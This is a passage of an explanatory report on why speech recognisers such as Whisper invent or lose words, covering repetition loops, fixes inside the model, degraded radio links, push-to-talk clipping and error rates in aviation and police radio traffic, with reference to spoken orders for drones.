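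The "no speech" score also covers the whole 30-second segment. If a commander speaks for two seconds and then keeps holding the button beside a running engine, the segment contains speech, so a low score is correct. Only the end marker can then prevent extra words. Zolkepli reports that vLLM, a popular program for running models on servers, offers neither threshold, so a developer who moves Whisper to it may lose the filter without noticing.

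### Repetition loops

The formula may also explain how loops start. Once the text contains the same phrase two or three times, another copy becomes a likely continuation, and each new copy makes the next one more likely. Clear audio should break the pattern, but weak audio may not.

Radford and colleagues found that loops were more frequent when the software always chose the most likely token. To reduce them, they kept five candidate texts and compared their total probabilities. They also compressed the finished text with gzip, a file compression program. Repetitive text compresses well, so if the text shrank by a factor of more than 2.4, the software transcribed the audio again with more randomness in its choice of tokens.

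For long recordings, the software also gives the decoder the text of the previous segment. This reduced the average word error rate (WER) from 10.2% to 10.0%, but on one of the seven test sets it raised the rate from 4.61% to 6.16%. Earlier text can help the decoder recognise an unclear word, but if the software invented that text, the invention becomes context for the next segment.

Real repetition can also trigger a loop. Glazer and colleagues observed that when a speaker said "hey" ten times, Whisper wrote it hundreds of times. Zolkepli tested this with 1,440 clips in which a word or sound occurred a known number of times. For large-v3, the ratio of written to spoken repeats was 1.00 at the 95th percentile, so at least 95% of its transcripts did not exceed the true count. For the faster "turbo" version, which has four decoder layers instead of 32, the ratio at the same percentile was 18.3.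 A radio call such as "abort, abort, abort" contains this kind of repetition.

Glazer and colleagues looked for the parts of Whisper's decoder that cause it to loop. They collected 102 English and Japanese recordings on which Whisper tended to loop, and replaced the internal values of one component at a time with values from a clean recording. Changes to cross-attention, the component through which the decoder draws on the audio, stopped many of the loops. Replacing the values in layer 23 alone stopped 76% of them, and also replacing those of a single unit in layer 18 raised the total to 89%. Changes to self-attention, through which the decoder draws on the text so far, had no measurable effect.

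That fits poorly with the explanation based on repeated text, which would place the fault in self-attention. A loop may begin because the decoder loses its place in the audio, and the repeated text may only keep it going. The experiment counted how often the repetition stopped, but a transcript without a loop can still be wrong.

### Why the same phrases keep appearing

Many invented phrases resemble those used at the end of a video. Zolkepli lists "thank you for watching", its Malay equivalent and the Russian for "to be continued". They probably come from subtitles. *Efficient Compression of Multitask Multilingual Speech Models* (2024) states that Whisper's training material came mainly from YouTube, although Radford and colleagues say only that it came from the internet. If subtitles thank the viewer while music plays, the training example pairs music with words that nobody spoke. OpenAI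 released the models but not the training recordings, so outsiders cannot count such examples.

Early versions of Whisper wrote plausible but almost always incorrect names for the person speaking. Radford and colleagues traced this to training transcripts that included speakers' names, which the model could rarely have worked out from 30 seconds of audio. Brief further training on transcripts without names removed the behaviour. This is good evidence that Whisper learns to add text when its training transcripts contain information missing from the audio.

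Stock phrases do not account for all invented text. In a collection of 4,421 recordings without voices, chosen because a model had failed on them, 53.6% of the texts from large-v3 exactly matched an entry in Zolkepli's list of 40,891 known inventions. The most common output that Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues found on city noise was the single word "so", in 55.2% of clips, and only 8.5% of the inventions were longer than five tokens. Longer inventions are more worrying, because a stray "so" is unlikely to make a drone move, and a list of known phrases will probably miss many of them.

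Other models also produce stock phrases. When Glazer and colleagues gave Qwen2-Audio's decoder partly processed representations of 400 recordings in English, Spanish and Chinese, it produced "Kids are talking by the door" at least once for 390 of them. The sentence probably comes from a collection of acted speech that researchers use to study emotion. Qwen2-Audio is a speech language model that takes audio directly, so removing the separate transcript does not remove the tendency to fall back on memorised text.

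### Can the fault pass from one model to another?

Developers often save money by using Whisper to transcribe large amounts of speech and training a new model on the result. Zolkepli argues that the new model can inherit Whisper's tendency to invent text even if the developers first remove the invented transcripts. If Whisper writes "thank you for watching" over a clip of music, the filter deletes the clip, so the new model never sees music paired with an empty transcript. It learns to transcribe clear speech, but not to leave the transcript empty when nobody is speaking.

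Speech collections widen the gap because their makers usually keep only the parts of recordings that contain speech. Zolkepli searched two collections for clips that made Whisper loop or write words where a voice activity detector detected no speech. The rate was 0.41% in GigaSpeech, whose clips follow the speech, and 54.70% in AudioSet, which contains uncut YouTube audio.

These figures show that the usual training material contains few of the relevant examples. Inheritance itself has been argued for but not measured. A direct test would train two copies of a model on the same machine-made transcripts and give only one the deleted clips with blank transcripts. Zolkepli's measurements cover Whisper and versions of it with further training, not models that learned from its transcripts.

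There is some contrary evidence. Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues cite a finding that Distil-Whisper, a smaller model trained on Whisper's filtered transcripts, hallucinates less than Whisper on long recordings. But long recordings consist mostly of speech, so the finding is weak evidence about silence. Nvidia trained Canary-1B-v2 partly on Whisper's transcripts, but also added non-speech audio, which provides the examples that Zolkepli says are missing.

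### Three attempts to find the fault inside Whisper

Three groups have tried to reduce the inventions by changing Whisper's internal values, and each worked on a different part of the model.

Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues studied the decoder's self-attention heads, the small units through which it draws on the text so far. Each layer has 20 heads. The researchers switched off one head number at a time across all layers and ran Whisper large-v3 on UrbanSound8K, a set of 8,732 short clips of city sounds. Whisper wrote text on fewer clips for eight of the head numbers and on more clips for the other twelve. Switching off heads 1, 6 and 11 together reduced the share of clips with text from 99.97% to 24.10%. However, the WER on LibriSpeech, a standard set of audiobook recordings, rose from 2.12% to 3.57% on the easier half and from 4.07% to 5.98% on the harder half, so these heads evidently also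 help with real speech.

They then trained only these heads further, using 105 hours of non-speech audio with blank transcripts. After five passes through the data, the rate on city noise was 15.51%, and the WER was almost unchanged at 2.19% and 4.13%. This is the best balance of the three studies, but the researchers chose both the heads and the number of passes on the same clips they used for the final score. The change was also larger than "three heads" suggests, because they trained the heads with those three numbers in all 32 layers, 96 in total, and the numbering within a layer is arbitrary.

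Aparin and colleagues reduced invented text by changing values inside Whisper's encoder. For large-v3, they used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that re-expresses each list of the encoder's internal values as a mixture of 50 features from a set of 10,240. A classifier then identified the features that best distinguished noise for which Whisper invented text from noise it correctly rejected. Shifting ten features in layers 26 and 32 reduced the share of non-speech clips with invented text from 86.88% to 27.33% on a test set of 26,963 clips.

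The abstract understates the damage to speech recognition by calling it small. On the two halves of LibriSpeech, the word error rate rose from 2.11% to 3.70% and from 4.02% to 7.58%. On one Chinese test set, the share of wrong characters rose from 9.29% to 59.92%. Aparin and colleagues suggest that the autoencoder was probably not trained on Chinese speech. Allied forces would have good reason to test any such change in every language they use.

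The third study, *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection*, worked on the decoder's combined output at a single layer (layer 28 in large-v3). Its researchers compared non-speech clips that led to invented text with clips that Whisper correctly left blank, and found up to four directions in which the internal values differed most. They then removed that part of the values while the model ran:

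$$\tilde{h} = h - \alpha\,(hB^{\top})B$$

Here $h$ is the list of values, $B$ contains the directions and $\alpha$ sets how much to remove. Across three sizes of Whisper and three sets of non-speech clips, the average rate of invented text fell from 31.31% to 2.44%. A version that intervened only when Whisper's "no speech" score was at least 0.05 (for large-v3) reduced the original rate to 3.74%.

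The intervention also discarded real speech. With the full version, large-v3 discarded 10.50% of the easier LibriSpeech recordings as non-speech, and with the gentler version it discarded 2.86%. Those recordings are of people reading books aloud in good conditions. Speech over a noisy radio would probably raise the "no speech" score, and so trigger the intervention, more often.

All three studies tested large-v3 on UrbanSound8K.

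| Change to large-v3 | Clips with invented text, before | After | WER on easier LibriSpeech half, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three head numbers switched off | 99.97% | 24.10% | 2.12% | 3.57% |
| Same heads trained further | 99.97% | 15.51% | 2.12% | 2.19% |
| Ten encoder features shifted in two layers | 95.98% | 19.88% | 2.11% | 3.70% |
| Directions removed, gentler version | 76.08% | 2.74% | 4.06% | 6.17% |
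| Directions removed, full version | 76.08% | 0.87% | 4.06% | 12.95% |

The starting rates differ although the model and the clips are the same. Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues counted any output, while the other two studies counted only text that passed a version of Whisper's filter. The last two rows therefore do not show that removing directions works better than training the heads.

### What these interventions can and cannot prove

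Different studies point to the decoder's self-attention, the encoder and a late decoder layer as the source of the invented text. The text more likely depends on a chain of steps running through all three than on a separate fault in each. If so, a change at any step can break the chain, and stopping the invented text by changing one part does not show that it starts there.

The "white lice" recordings show the same thing within one experiment. For each of Whisper's 153 errors, Glazer and colleagues replaced the values of one component at a time with values from white noise. At least one replacement restored the spoken word in 136 cases. Changes to the encoder worked in 130 of them and changes to the decoder in 126, so about 120 errors could be repaired by changing either one. Glazer and colleagues conclude that the encoder also holds expectations about likely words. This is reasonable, since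 disrupting an encoder without such expectations would probably not improve a transcript. But the result does not show whether the encoder or the decoder caused any particular error.

A model may also invent less text because it has become worse at transcription overall. When Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues trained the whole decoder on noise with blank transcripts, the rate of invented text fell to 0.01%, but the WER on speech rose to 100%. When Aparin and colleagues altered the first encoder layer of a smaller Whisper model, it wrote text for 0.89% of non-speech clips, but its WER on easy speech was 124%. Any claim to have found the source of hallucination should therefore be tested on real speech as well, preferably speech as poor in quality as the audio that causes hallucinations. These studies tested recognition mainly on clean or read recordings.

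An intervention also cannot show why the model learned the behaviour. The cause may be mismatched subtitles, too few silent examples or something else in the training, and a change to the finished model could suppress the behaviour in any of those cases. Researchers would have to train comparable models on different data to tell these causes apart.

All three studies also measured success on clips with no speech. An order half covered by static is a harder case, because the recogniser must transcribe the audible words without inventing others to fill the gap. A change that makes Whisper reject more segments as non-speech might discard the whole order, or leave an invented ending in place because the segment contains speech.

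## Experiments that degrade speech as a radio does

The groups that tried to repair Whisper tested it mainly on clean or read speech, but radio degrades spoken orders. To measure the effect, researchers degrade recordings whose words they already know and count the errors in the transcripts. They can change one thing at a time and so link a rise in errors to its cause, which recordings of real radio traffic rarely allow. However, they test only the kinds of damage they think to include.

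### How a radio link changes a voice

A radio channel carries only some of the frequencies in a voice. A traditional telephone line passes about 300 to 3,400 hertz, and in *A Database for Research on Detection and Enhancement of Speech*, Heitkaemper, Schmalenstroeer and colleagues (2021) had 2.7 kilohertz of bandwidth for the speech they sent over a long-range link. Much of the energy in "s" and "f" lies above those limits, so "six" can sound like "fix". Spelling alphabets reduce this confusion by using words that differ in several places, such as "Sierra" and "Foxtrot". Whisper accepts frequencies up to 8,000 hertz, so a narrow channel leaves much of its input almost empty.

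On narrow digital channels, the codec is usually a vocoder, which sends a short description of each slice of speech instead of the sound wave. The description includes the pitch, the strength of different frequencies and whether the vocal cords are vibrating, and the receiving radio generates a new voice from it. Project 25 (P25), the digital standard for US police and fire radios, has two main versions, and the Phase 2 vocoder uses half the bit rate of the Phase 1 vocoder. Pieper, Frey and colleagues (2019), in *Mission Critical Voice Quality of Experience Access Time Measurement Methods*, measured the effect at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) with a program that estimates how well listeners would recognise test words. In a quiet laboratory with a good signal, analogue radios scored 0.984 on a scale from 0 to 1, P25 Phase 1 scored 0.973 and Phase 2 scored 0.910.

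A weak or jammed signal also corrupts some of the bits. Each bit of a vocoder's output affects a whole slice of speech, so a few wrong bits can change a vowel or replace a consonant with a buzz. The errors tend to come in bursts because a hill or a passing vehicle blocks the signal for much longer than it takes to send one bit.

Engine and rotor noise degrades speech earlier, at the microphone. An engine's broadband noise covers quiet consonants, while a propeller adds a tone at the rate its blades pass. A two-bladed propeller turning 6,000 times a minute produces a tone at 200 hertz, within the pitch range of human voices. A vocoder is designed to encode a single voice, so it may encode the voice and the propeller together as one strange voice. *Conducting Mission-Critical Voice Experiments with Automated Speech Recognition and Crowdsourcing* cites a listening study that used the loud background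 noise firefighters work in. Listeners understood analogue radio better than early P25 radios, and in some of the noises they could not understand any system well. In a follow-up, updated P25 radios did better than analogue, so results for one generation of codec may not hold for the next.

### Number plates over a damaged digital link

The same paper on public-safety radio contains the most direct comparison of people and recognisers on damaged radio speech. The researchers, most of them at Columbia University, used a synthetic female voice to make 60 recordings. Each began with "Reporting license plate", followed by a random New Jersey number plate read out in the NATO alphabet. A made-up example is "Kilo four two Bravo Delta Tango" for K42BDT.

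The researchers encoded the recordings with either the P25 Phase 2 codec or AMR wideband, a mobile phone codec that keeps a wider range of frequencies. They then corrupted the encoded bits with the Gilbert-Elliott model, in which the channel switches at random between a good state and a bad one that causes errors. They kept the chance of entering the bad state at 1% and set the size of the error bursts to 1, 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10. Finally, they decoded the result back into sound.

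The researchers recruited 29 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each person heard all 60 recordings once and typed in the plates. The researchers excluded three trials with playback faults, which left 1,737 human trials. A program they call a robot then gave the same recordings to Google's speech-to-text service and to the medium and large versions of Whisper. The researchers scored each answer by the number of single-character changes needed to turn it into the correct plate.

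| Codec | Error bursts | Google | Whisper medium | Whisper large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMR wideband | 1 | People better | People better | No significant difference |
| AMR wideband | 2 to 10 | People better | People better | People better |
| P25 Phase 2 | 1 | People better | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| P25 Phase 2 | 2 to 10 | People better | People better | People better |

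The gap between people and recognisers grew as the bursts became longer. On a cautious reading, Whisper was about as good as an untrained listener on P25 speech that arrived intact, and worse once the link introduced errors. The paper concludes that Whisper outperformed people on short bursts with P25, but the evidence is weak because the advantage was not statistically significant and, according to a caption in the paper, the burst size of 1 was really the condition with no bit errors. The chance of a burst stayed the same, so longer bursts probably also meant more wrong bits in total, and the experiment cannot show whether length matters by itself.

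People did better with AMR wideband than with P25 at every burst size. Whisper did better with P25 at the two smallest sizes and with AMR wideband from size 4 upwards. An engineer who chooses a codec because people do better with it may therefore choose the wrong one for a recogniser.

The robot's processing may explain part of the recognisers' disadvantage. To extract the plate, the robot deleted the opening phrase and a standard list of very common English words, then matched each remaining word to the most similar word in the NATO alphabet. The matching step helps, much as the fixed grammars did in the cockpit trials. But the list includes "to", "too" and "for", so if a recogniser wrote "to" for "two", the robot would probably have deleted the digit. The researchers also did not use Google's options for specialised vocabulary. The reported total of 3,584 trials for people and recognisers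 together is also hard to explain, because 29 full runs by each of the three recognisers would have brought it to nearly 7,000. Some recogniser runs may be missing from the statistical tests.

Trained listeners might have beaten the recognisers by more. The researchers planned to test first responders, but ran the experiment online because of the pandemic and the difficulty of recruiting them. A police dispatcher knows the NATO alphabet and is used to the sound of a damaged digital voice, so a fragment like "-vember" is enough to recognise "November". The online workers may have been hearing both for the first time, on whatever speakers they had at home. Outside the experiment, a listener can also ask the sender to repeat a message. But a soldier under fire has less attention to spare than someone typing number plates at a desk.

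The recordings were also easier to transcribe than real orders. They used one clear synthetic voice with no background noise or stress, and each plate had the same pattern of letters and digits. A free-form order would give the recogniser more chances to write plausible words that don't match the audio.

### Fading on long-range links

High-frequency (HF) radio can reach thousands of kilometres without satellites or masts, because upper layers of the atmosphere reflect the signal back to the ground. Armed forces value it for that reason. But different layers return separate copies of the signal, which arrive at slightly different times. The usual model of this, the Watterson model, has two paths:

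$$y(t) = x(t)\,G_1(t) + x(t-d)\,G_2(t)$$

Here $x$ is the transmitted signal, $y$ is the received signal, $d$ is the delay between the two copies, and $G_1$ and $G_2$ are random strengths that change slowly. The copies add up at some frequencies and cancel at others. With a delay of 2 milliseconds, the cancelled frequencies are 500 hertz apart, so about five fall within a voice channel. These gaps move and change depth as the atmosphere shifts, so a vowel may lose one part of its sound at the start of a sentence and another part a second later.

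The standard way to send voice over HF is still single sideband, an analogue method dating from 1915. *RADE* (Rowe and Valin, 2025) presents a replacement that uses neural networks for the codec and much of the radio processing. Formal listening tests of its intelligibility were beyond the team's resources, according to FreeDV's *Testing RADE with Automatic Speech Recognition* (2024), so they used Whisper instead of human listeners. They passed 500 audiobook recordings through simulated radio links and measured Whisper's word error rate (WER).

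Rowe and Valin treated a WER of 30% as the point where a link is barely usable, and 5% as good quality. RADE reached 30% with a signal 4 decibels weaker than single sideband needed, and 5% with a signal 13 decibels weaker, about a twentieth of the power. Both gains were the same with and without fading.

These thresholds suit conversation better than orders to machines. At a WER of 5%, about one six-word order in four would contain a wrong word if errors were independent. Real errors cluster, so fewer orders would contain one, but the rate would still be high for orders that move an aircraft.

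An older digital system in the comparison, FreeDV 700D, failed abruptly when the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) fell to about −2 decibels. Digital radios send extra bits that let the receiver repair errors, and once there are too many errors to repair, the speech becomes unintelligible. Single sideband gets gradually noisier as the SNR falls. A listener can easily notice a sudden failure, but a gradual decline produces more half-clear audio, in which a recogniser's language prior can override the sound.

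Whisper is an imperfect substitute for a human listener. Rowe and Valin note that trained operators commonly use FreeDV 700D even though it scored poorly, and that skilled operators can use single sideband at an SNR as low as 0 decibels. For spoken orders to drones, though, the recogniser's own errors matter more than what a human would understand. RADE's figures come from simulated links. Amateur operators also sent recordings in four languages over real links of up to 14,000 kilometres, but this demonstration produced only audio samples, not error rates.

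Heitkaemper and colleagues collected speech from real radio links by broadcasting audiobook recordings from an amateur station in Paderborn, Germany, and recording them through receivers in six European countries. They gathered 176 hours of audio, about 13% of it speech, and aligned each recording with the clean original. The same transmission could arrive almost clean in one place and badly distorted in another. The receivers adjusted their volume automatically, so the background noise level also changed quickly. Other amateurs sometimes broadcast close to the same frequency.

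The researchers used the collection to test voice activity detectors. A neural network detected 95.6% of the speech, compared with 85.9% for an older statistical method. The scoring excluded mistakes within half a second of the start or end of each stretch of speech. This is a common rule, but it means a detector could miss the word "not" at the start of an order without the mistake being counted.

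### Telephone damage and short dropouts

A telephone network degrades speech in some of the same ways as a radio. In *TeleASR-Amharic*, Marilign, Molero and colleagues (2026) studied how this affects recognisers, using the example of calls to Ethiopia's national telephone company. The real calls contained private information, so the researchers had eight people record 30.6 hours of scripted customer-service conversations in a studio, then degraded the recordings to resemble calls over the network.

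Their harshest fixed condition imitates a poor second-generation mobile connection. It keeps only frequencies from 400 to 2,500 hertz, evens out the volume, distorts the signal, adds noise and electrical hum, and silences the audio completely one to three times, for 50 to 200 milliseconds each time. A 200-millisecond gap can remove a short word or a spoken digit. The model with the best average across all conditions had a WER of 40.6% on clean studio speech and 79.4% under this condition.

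The rise cannot all be due to the gaps, because the condition combines several kinds of damage. The absolute figures are also a poor guide to English, for which recognisers have far more training material. The change in ranking is more useful. OmniASR-LLM-7B, a larger recogniser that uses a language model as its decoder, was the best on clean studio speech, with a WER of 31.6%. In a much milder condition that imitates a modern phone call, its WER rose to 84.3%, while the other model's rose only to 49.3%. An armed force that chose a recogniser by its score on clean speech could therefore choose the worse one for its radios.

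Marilign and colleagues reduced errors on degraded speech by training the Amharic model on another 1,115 hours of speech, with simulated telephone damage added to a tenth of the recordings. The WER fell from 79.4% to 60.7% in the harshest condition but rose slightly on ordinary read speech, from 23.2% to 25.8%. Most of the improvement came from the additional speech rather than the simulated damage, so an armed force would probably need many hours of its own recordings to get a similar benefit.

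### Does cleaning the audio first help?

*When Audio Separation Hurts Zero-Shot ASR*, a 2026 paper on Bengali and English speech, reports that Whisper gave worse results when software isolated the voice before transcription. Removing noise before recognition used to work well, and the paper cites a case in which it cut the WER by more than 30% in relative terms.

Chondhekar, Murukuri and colleagues (2025), in *When De-noising Hurts*, ran a larger test at an Indian company that makes software for doctors. They added three types of noise at three levels to 500 recordings of mock consultations, then transcribed the original and noisy versions with four recognisers, with and without the noise remover MetricGAN+. Noise removal increased the errors in all 40 combinations, including those with no added noise, by 1.1 to 46.6 percentage points. The following error rates are for hospital background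 noise at an SNR of 10 decibels, with a version of WER that ignores differences such as "5 mg" and "five milligrams".

| Recogniser | Noisy audio | After noise removal |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v3 | 8.82% | 25.83% |
| Nvidia Parakeet | 10.86% | 16.79% |
| Google Gemini 2.0 Flash | 7.34% | 12.32% |
| Parrotlet-a (trained for Indian healthcare) | 4.22% | 9.24% |

This is strong evidence against running audio through that program before it reaches these recognisers. It is weaker evidence against noise removal in general, because the study tested only one remover, which its makers had optimised for how speech sounds to people. The noise was also mild by military standards. In the Air Force's cockpit recordings, one pilot's voice was weaker than the noise around him.

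Ochiai, Iwamoto and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Processing Distortions*, offer an explanation. They split the cleaned signal $\hat{s}$ into four parts:

$$\hat{s} = s_{\text{target}} + e_{\text{interf}} + e_{\text{noise}} + e_{\text{artif}}$$

A cleaned recording contains the wanted voice, traces of other voices, traces of the noise, and artefacts, which are sounds created by the cleaning program. The researchers varied the size of each kind of error separately and measured the effect on recognition. Artefacts did by far the most harm. A likely reason is that modern recognisers are trained on a great deal of noisy speech, but artefacts vary too much for any training set to cover them well.

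Ochiai and colleagues tested two remedies, both of which reduced artefacts while letting more of the ordinary noise through. The simpler one mixes some of the original noisy audio back into the cleaned version, and the other trains the cleaning program with a heavier penalty for artefacts. Both improved recognition, including on real recordings. They also note that the standard way to handle noise is now to use several microphones, which can favour sound from the speaker's direction. A vehicle has room for several microphones, but a soldier's headset often does not.

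Enhancement can therefore help a recogniser, but only if its designers test it with that recogniser, since audio that sounds better to a person may not be transcribed more accurately. Chondhekar and colleagues point out that computers often apply noise suppression to microphone audio by default, and military headsets and radios may do the same. A team that tests its recogniser on raw recordings may then get different results in the field.

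### The missing first half-second

Noise removal cannot restore words lost to push-to-talk clipping. The risk of clipping is greatest on trunked networks, where many radios share a small set of frequencies and a repeater assigns a channel each time a user presses the button. Most systems beep when the channel is ready.

NIST's public-safety communications group measured how long a radio user has to wait after pressing the button for the first word to be intelligible. Pieper and colleagues connected pairs of radios to a computer, played short words such as "hook" and "west", and pressed the button electronically at different moments, in steps of 20 milliseconds. *Mission Critical Voice Quality of Experience Access Time Measurement Method Addendum* (Greene, Frey and colleagues, 2020) reports the same test with encryption, which military users would normally need. The table gives the wait, in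 milliseconds, needed to reach 85% estimated intelligibility.

| System | Unencrypted | Encrypted |
|---|---|---|
| P25, radio to radio | 127 | 174 |
| P25 trunked, Phase 1 | 643 | 696 |
| P25 trunked, Phase 2 | 655 | 701 |
| Early push-to-talk over mobile network (LTE) | 104 | Not tested |

These figures come from a laboratory network with few users, and Pieper and colleagues expect the delay to depend on the number of users. Greene and colleagues also found that the early mobile-network version sometimes inserted a pause in the middle of a word.

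Suppose a commander sees that a drone is about to attack the wrong vehicle and says "Do not engage". She starts speaking 150 milliseconds after pressing the button on a trunked Phase 1 radio, so the radio cuts off roughly the first half-second of what she says. If "Do not" takes half a second, the radio transmits only "engage".

The word arrives loud and clear, so a noise filter has nothing to remove and a voice activity detector correctly detects speech. The recogniser outputs "Engage", an accurate transcript of the audio it received. Whisper's checks for silence, improbable text and repetition would all pass it. The language model then matches it to a valid action on its list, and nothing in the transcript should lower its confidence. The WER is 67% when measured against what the commander said, but the software has no access to her original words.

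Letting go of the button early can do similar harm, for example by cutting "Advance when the barrage lifts" to "Advance". The effect of clipping in the middle of a word is less predictable. In the tests on P25 radios, Pieper and colleagues sometimes received garbled speech that did not resemble the word they had sent. They suspected that the vocoder was encoding a slice that contained only part of a word. A human would probably ask for a repeat, but a recogniser may turn the garbled sound into a real word.

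The safest habit is to wait for the beep, but people in a hurry forget. Putting the drone's name first helps, because the radio then cuts off the name rather than the "not", and software can reject an order with no addressee. A system could also record when the user pressed the button and when the channel opened, and ask for a repeat if the voice started in between. Or the transmitting radio could store the voice until the channel is ready. The order would arrive about two-thirds of a second late on a trunked P25 system, no later than if the commander had waited for the beep.

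## Recordings of real radio traffic

Researchers control how speech is degraded in a laboratory test, but on a working radio net, clipped openings, static, slang and two people talking at once can all affect the same message while the speakers are busy with other tasks. Aviation has the best records of how well people cope with these conditions, because air traffic control facilities record their frequencies and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has published several analyses of the tapes since the early 1990s.

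### How readback works

When a controller tells a pilot to climb, turn or change radio frequency, the pilot should repeat the instruction and give the aircraft's call sign. Researchers call a wrong repetition a readback error and the controller's failure to correct it a hearback error.

A controller can check what the pilot heard only if the pilot repeats the instruction. A pilot who just answers "roger" may have misheard the altitude, and the controller cannot tell. Cardosi, Brett and Han (1996), in *An Analysis of TRACON (Terminal Radar Approach Control) Controller-Pilot Voice Communications*, examined 48 hours of tape from eight US facilities that handle aircraft near busy airports. Pilots repeated the whole instruction 60% of the time and part of it 26% of the time. Otherwise they said "roger", asked a question or did not answer, and 15 times they only clicked the microphone button.

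In 79 cases, the pilot answered with a different call sign from the one the controller had used, and 53% of these mismatches went uncorrected. One crew accepted an instruction to turn and descend that the controller had given to another aircraft of the same airline. For a platoon leader with several drones, the equivalent is an order that moves the wrong drone.

Controllers can miss errors in a pilot's readback because people tend to hear what they expect. One controller said "Fly heading three one zero and reduce speed to two one zero", and the pilot replied with three ten as the speed and two ten as the heading. The controller missed the swap, probably because the reply contained both of the right numbers. Expectation also helps, since a pilot who knows an airport can follow a long but familiar instruction. A speech recogniser's language prior likewise helps it transcribe familiar phrases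 but can make it mishear unexpected ones.

Readback errors are only an approximate measure of mishearing. A pilot may understand an instruction but misspeak when repeating it. One pilot on the tapes repeated a frequency correctly and then dialled the wrong one. A pilot who mishears and says only "roger" does not appear in the count.

### How often people get it wrong

Lennertz, Cardosi and colleagues repeated this kind of count on ten hours of traffic from June 2016 in *Analysis of Controller-Pilot Voice Communications from Kansas City Air Route Traffic Control* (2017). The centre handles aircraft cruising between airports.

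| | Near eight airports (1996 report) | Kansas City, cruising (2016 recordings) |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 9,409 | 1,169 |
| Wrong readbacks | 81 (0.9%) | 9 (0.8%) |
| Wrong readbacks left uncorrected | 32 (40%) | 2 (22%) |
| Pilot requests for a repeat | 127 (1.3%) | 28 (2.4%) |

In the 1996 report, about one instruction in 300 ended with a wrong readback that nobody corrected. The Kansas City sample has too few errors to show whether controllers have become better at catching them.

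In both samples, pilots asked for a repeat more often than they read back something wrong. A pilot who asks for a repeat has noticed a problem. A recogniser that always writes its best guess removes that safeguard, unless another part of the system requests a repeat.

In the 1996 report, controllers missed 21% of wrong altitudes and 24% of wrong frequencies, but 55% of wrong headings and 50% of wrong speeds. Cardosi and colleagues suggest that controllers assign the same altitudes and frequencies again and again, so a wrong one stands out. A grid reference is more like a heading, because almost any digits are plausible.

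Long instructions also caused more errors. Those with four or more pieces of information made up 26% of readbacks but 51% of the errors. The error rate fell from 3.6% for five pieces to 0.7% for six, but the second figure is based on only two errors.

In *The Outcome of ATC Message Length and Complexity*, Prinzo, Hendrix and Hendrix (2009) analysed 51 hours of radio traffic from cruising flights in 2006 and classified about 71% of pilots' responses as faulty. In nearly all of these the pilot had only left something out, and 4.0% of all responses contained a substituted or transposed item. The result differs greatly from that of Cardosi and colleagues, partly because Cardosi's team treated a radio frequency as one piece of information, whereas Prinzo's team treated every digit as something a pilot could omit or change.

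Chen, Kopald and colleagues (2017), in *Read Back Error Detection using Automatic Speech Recognition*, cite another study of traffic near airports, in which 6% of readbacks were wrong and controllers left 92% of the errors uncorrected. Their own work at MITRE suggests one reason controllers correct so few. In 150 exchanges at New York's Kennedy airport, controllers apparently let some differences pass on purpose. One pilot, for instance, left out the direction of a turn, but there was probably only one sensible way to reach the destination. A program that flags every difference between an order and its readback would therefore produce many false alarms.

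Few of these errors lead to an incident. Chen and colleagues estimated that one wrong readback in about 407,000 contributes to an aircraft entering a runway without permission. They assumed one wrong readback per hour on each of two frequencies at some 500 towers, and their result holds only if every tower is busy day and night. The true risk per error is probably higher, because there were probably fewer errors behind the 129 incidents over six years. It would still be small, partly because pilots can see the runway and controllers can see the aircraft, whereas a drone that has accepted the wrong grid reference may have nobody watching it.

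### Police radio in Chicago

Recognisers do much worse on real radio traffic than their scores on clean speech suggest. Srivastava, Chou and colleagues (2024) collected 62,080 transmissions (46 hours) between Chicago police officers and their dispatchers for *Speech Recognition for Analysis of Police Radio Communication*. Many are very short, and numbers are common. "Fourteen twelve", for example, is the call sign of the unit patrolling beat 1412.

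Whisper large-v2 had a word error rate (WER) of 2.7% on audiobook recordings, 19.7% on clean but accented speech and 57.4% on the police radio. Its successor, large-v3, still had a WER of 51.4% on the police radio. The next table breaks down the errors of several recognisers on the same part of the police recordings, as percentages of the words spoken.

| Recogniser | Substituted | Deleted | Inserted | WER |
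|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v3 | 26.2% | 11.2% | 14.0% | 51.4% |
| Nvidia Parakeet transducer | 19.9% | 28.1% | 2.8% | 50.8% |
| Nvidia CTC model | 29.7% | 19.7% | 4.4% | 53.8% |
| Nvidia CTC model, after training on police radio | 13.8% | 9.2% | 4.0% | 27.0% |

Whisper and the Parakeet transducer have almost the same WER, but Whisper inserted five times as many words and the transducer dropped more than twice as many. Whisper's insertions fit the earlier explanation of why its decoder writes words that nobody spoke, though not every inserted word is a hallucination. Neither model is clearly safer for transcribing orders, because deleting "not" is as bad as inserting "fire".

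People also found the recordings hard. Transcribers marked at least one stretch as unintelligible in about 13% of transmissions. When two transcribers worked on the same audio, their texts differed by a median of 25.9% for professionals and 28.9% for the others. Srivastava and colleagues regard this difference as a rough measure of human performance, and the best recogniser is close to it. Some of the difference is probably about spelling, which makes the recogniser look better by comparison. However, people had the advantage of hearing long recordings with the surrounding conversation, while the software received one transmission at a time.

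These figures aren't directly comparable with the pilots' much lower 1%. The transcribers' figure counts every wrong word, including "a" written for "the", while the pilots' figure counts instructions with a wrong item. Pilots also know what to expect and can ask for a repeat. Police officers ask for repeats too, and in interviews many asked the researchers to replay clips.

Neither Whisper nor the Nvidia models could mark a passage as unintelligible. Srivastava and colleagues built their own models that could, but these often marked passages that the transcribers had understood. A recogniser that marks unintelligible speech would be valuable for orders, but only if it marks the right passages.

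Their tests date from 2024, so they do not cover more recent recognisers.

### Training on local speech

The large improvement in the last row of the table came from fine-tuning, which means continuing a finished recogniser's training on a smaller set of recordings from the place where people will use it. The model then learns the sound of those radios, the local names and jargon, and the transcribers' conventions. Srivastava and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 33 hours of police radio. They kept two of the city's dispatch zones out of the training data, and the WER there was 30 to 31%, only slightly worse than in the other zones. The benefit therefore extended to speakers and places that were not in the training data, at least within one city and one police force.

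They also trained a smaller model on only the 33 hours. Its WER on this kind of audio was 51.9%, about the same as that of Whisper large-v3, which has nearly 40 times as many parameters and which OpenAI trained on about 5 million hours of general speech.

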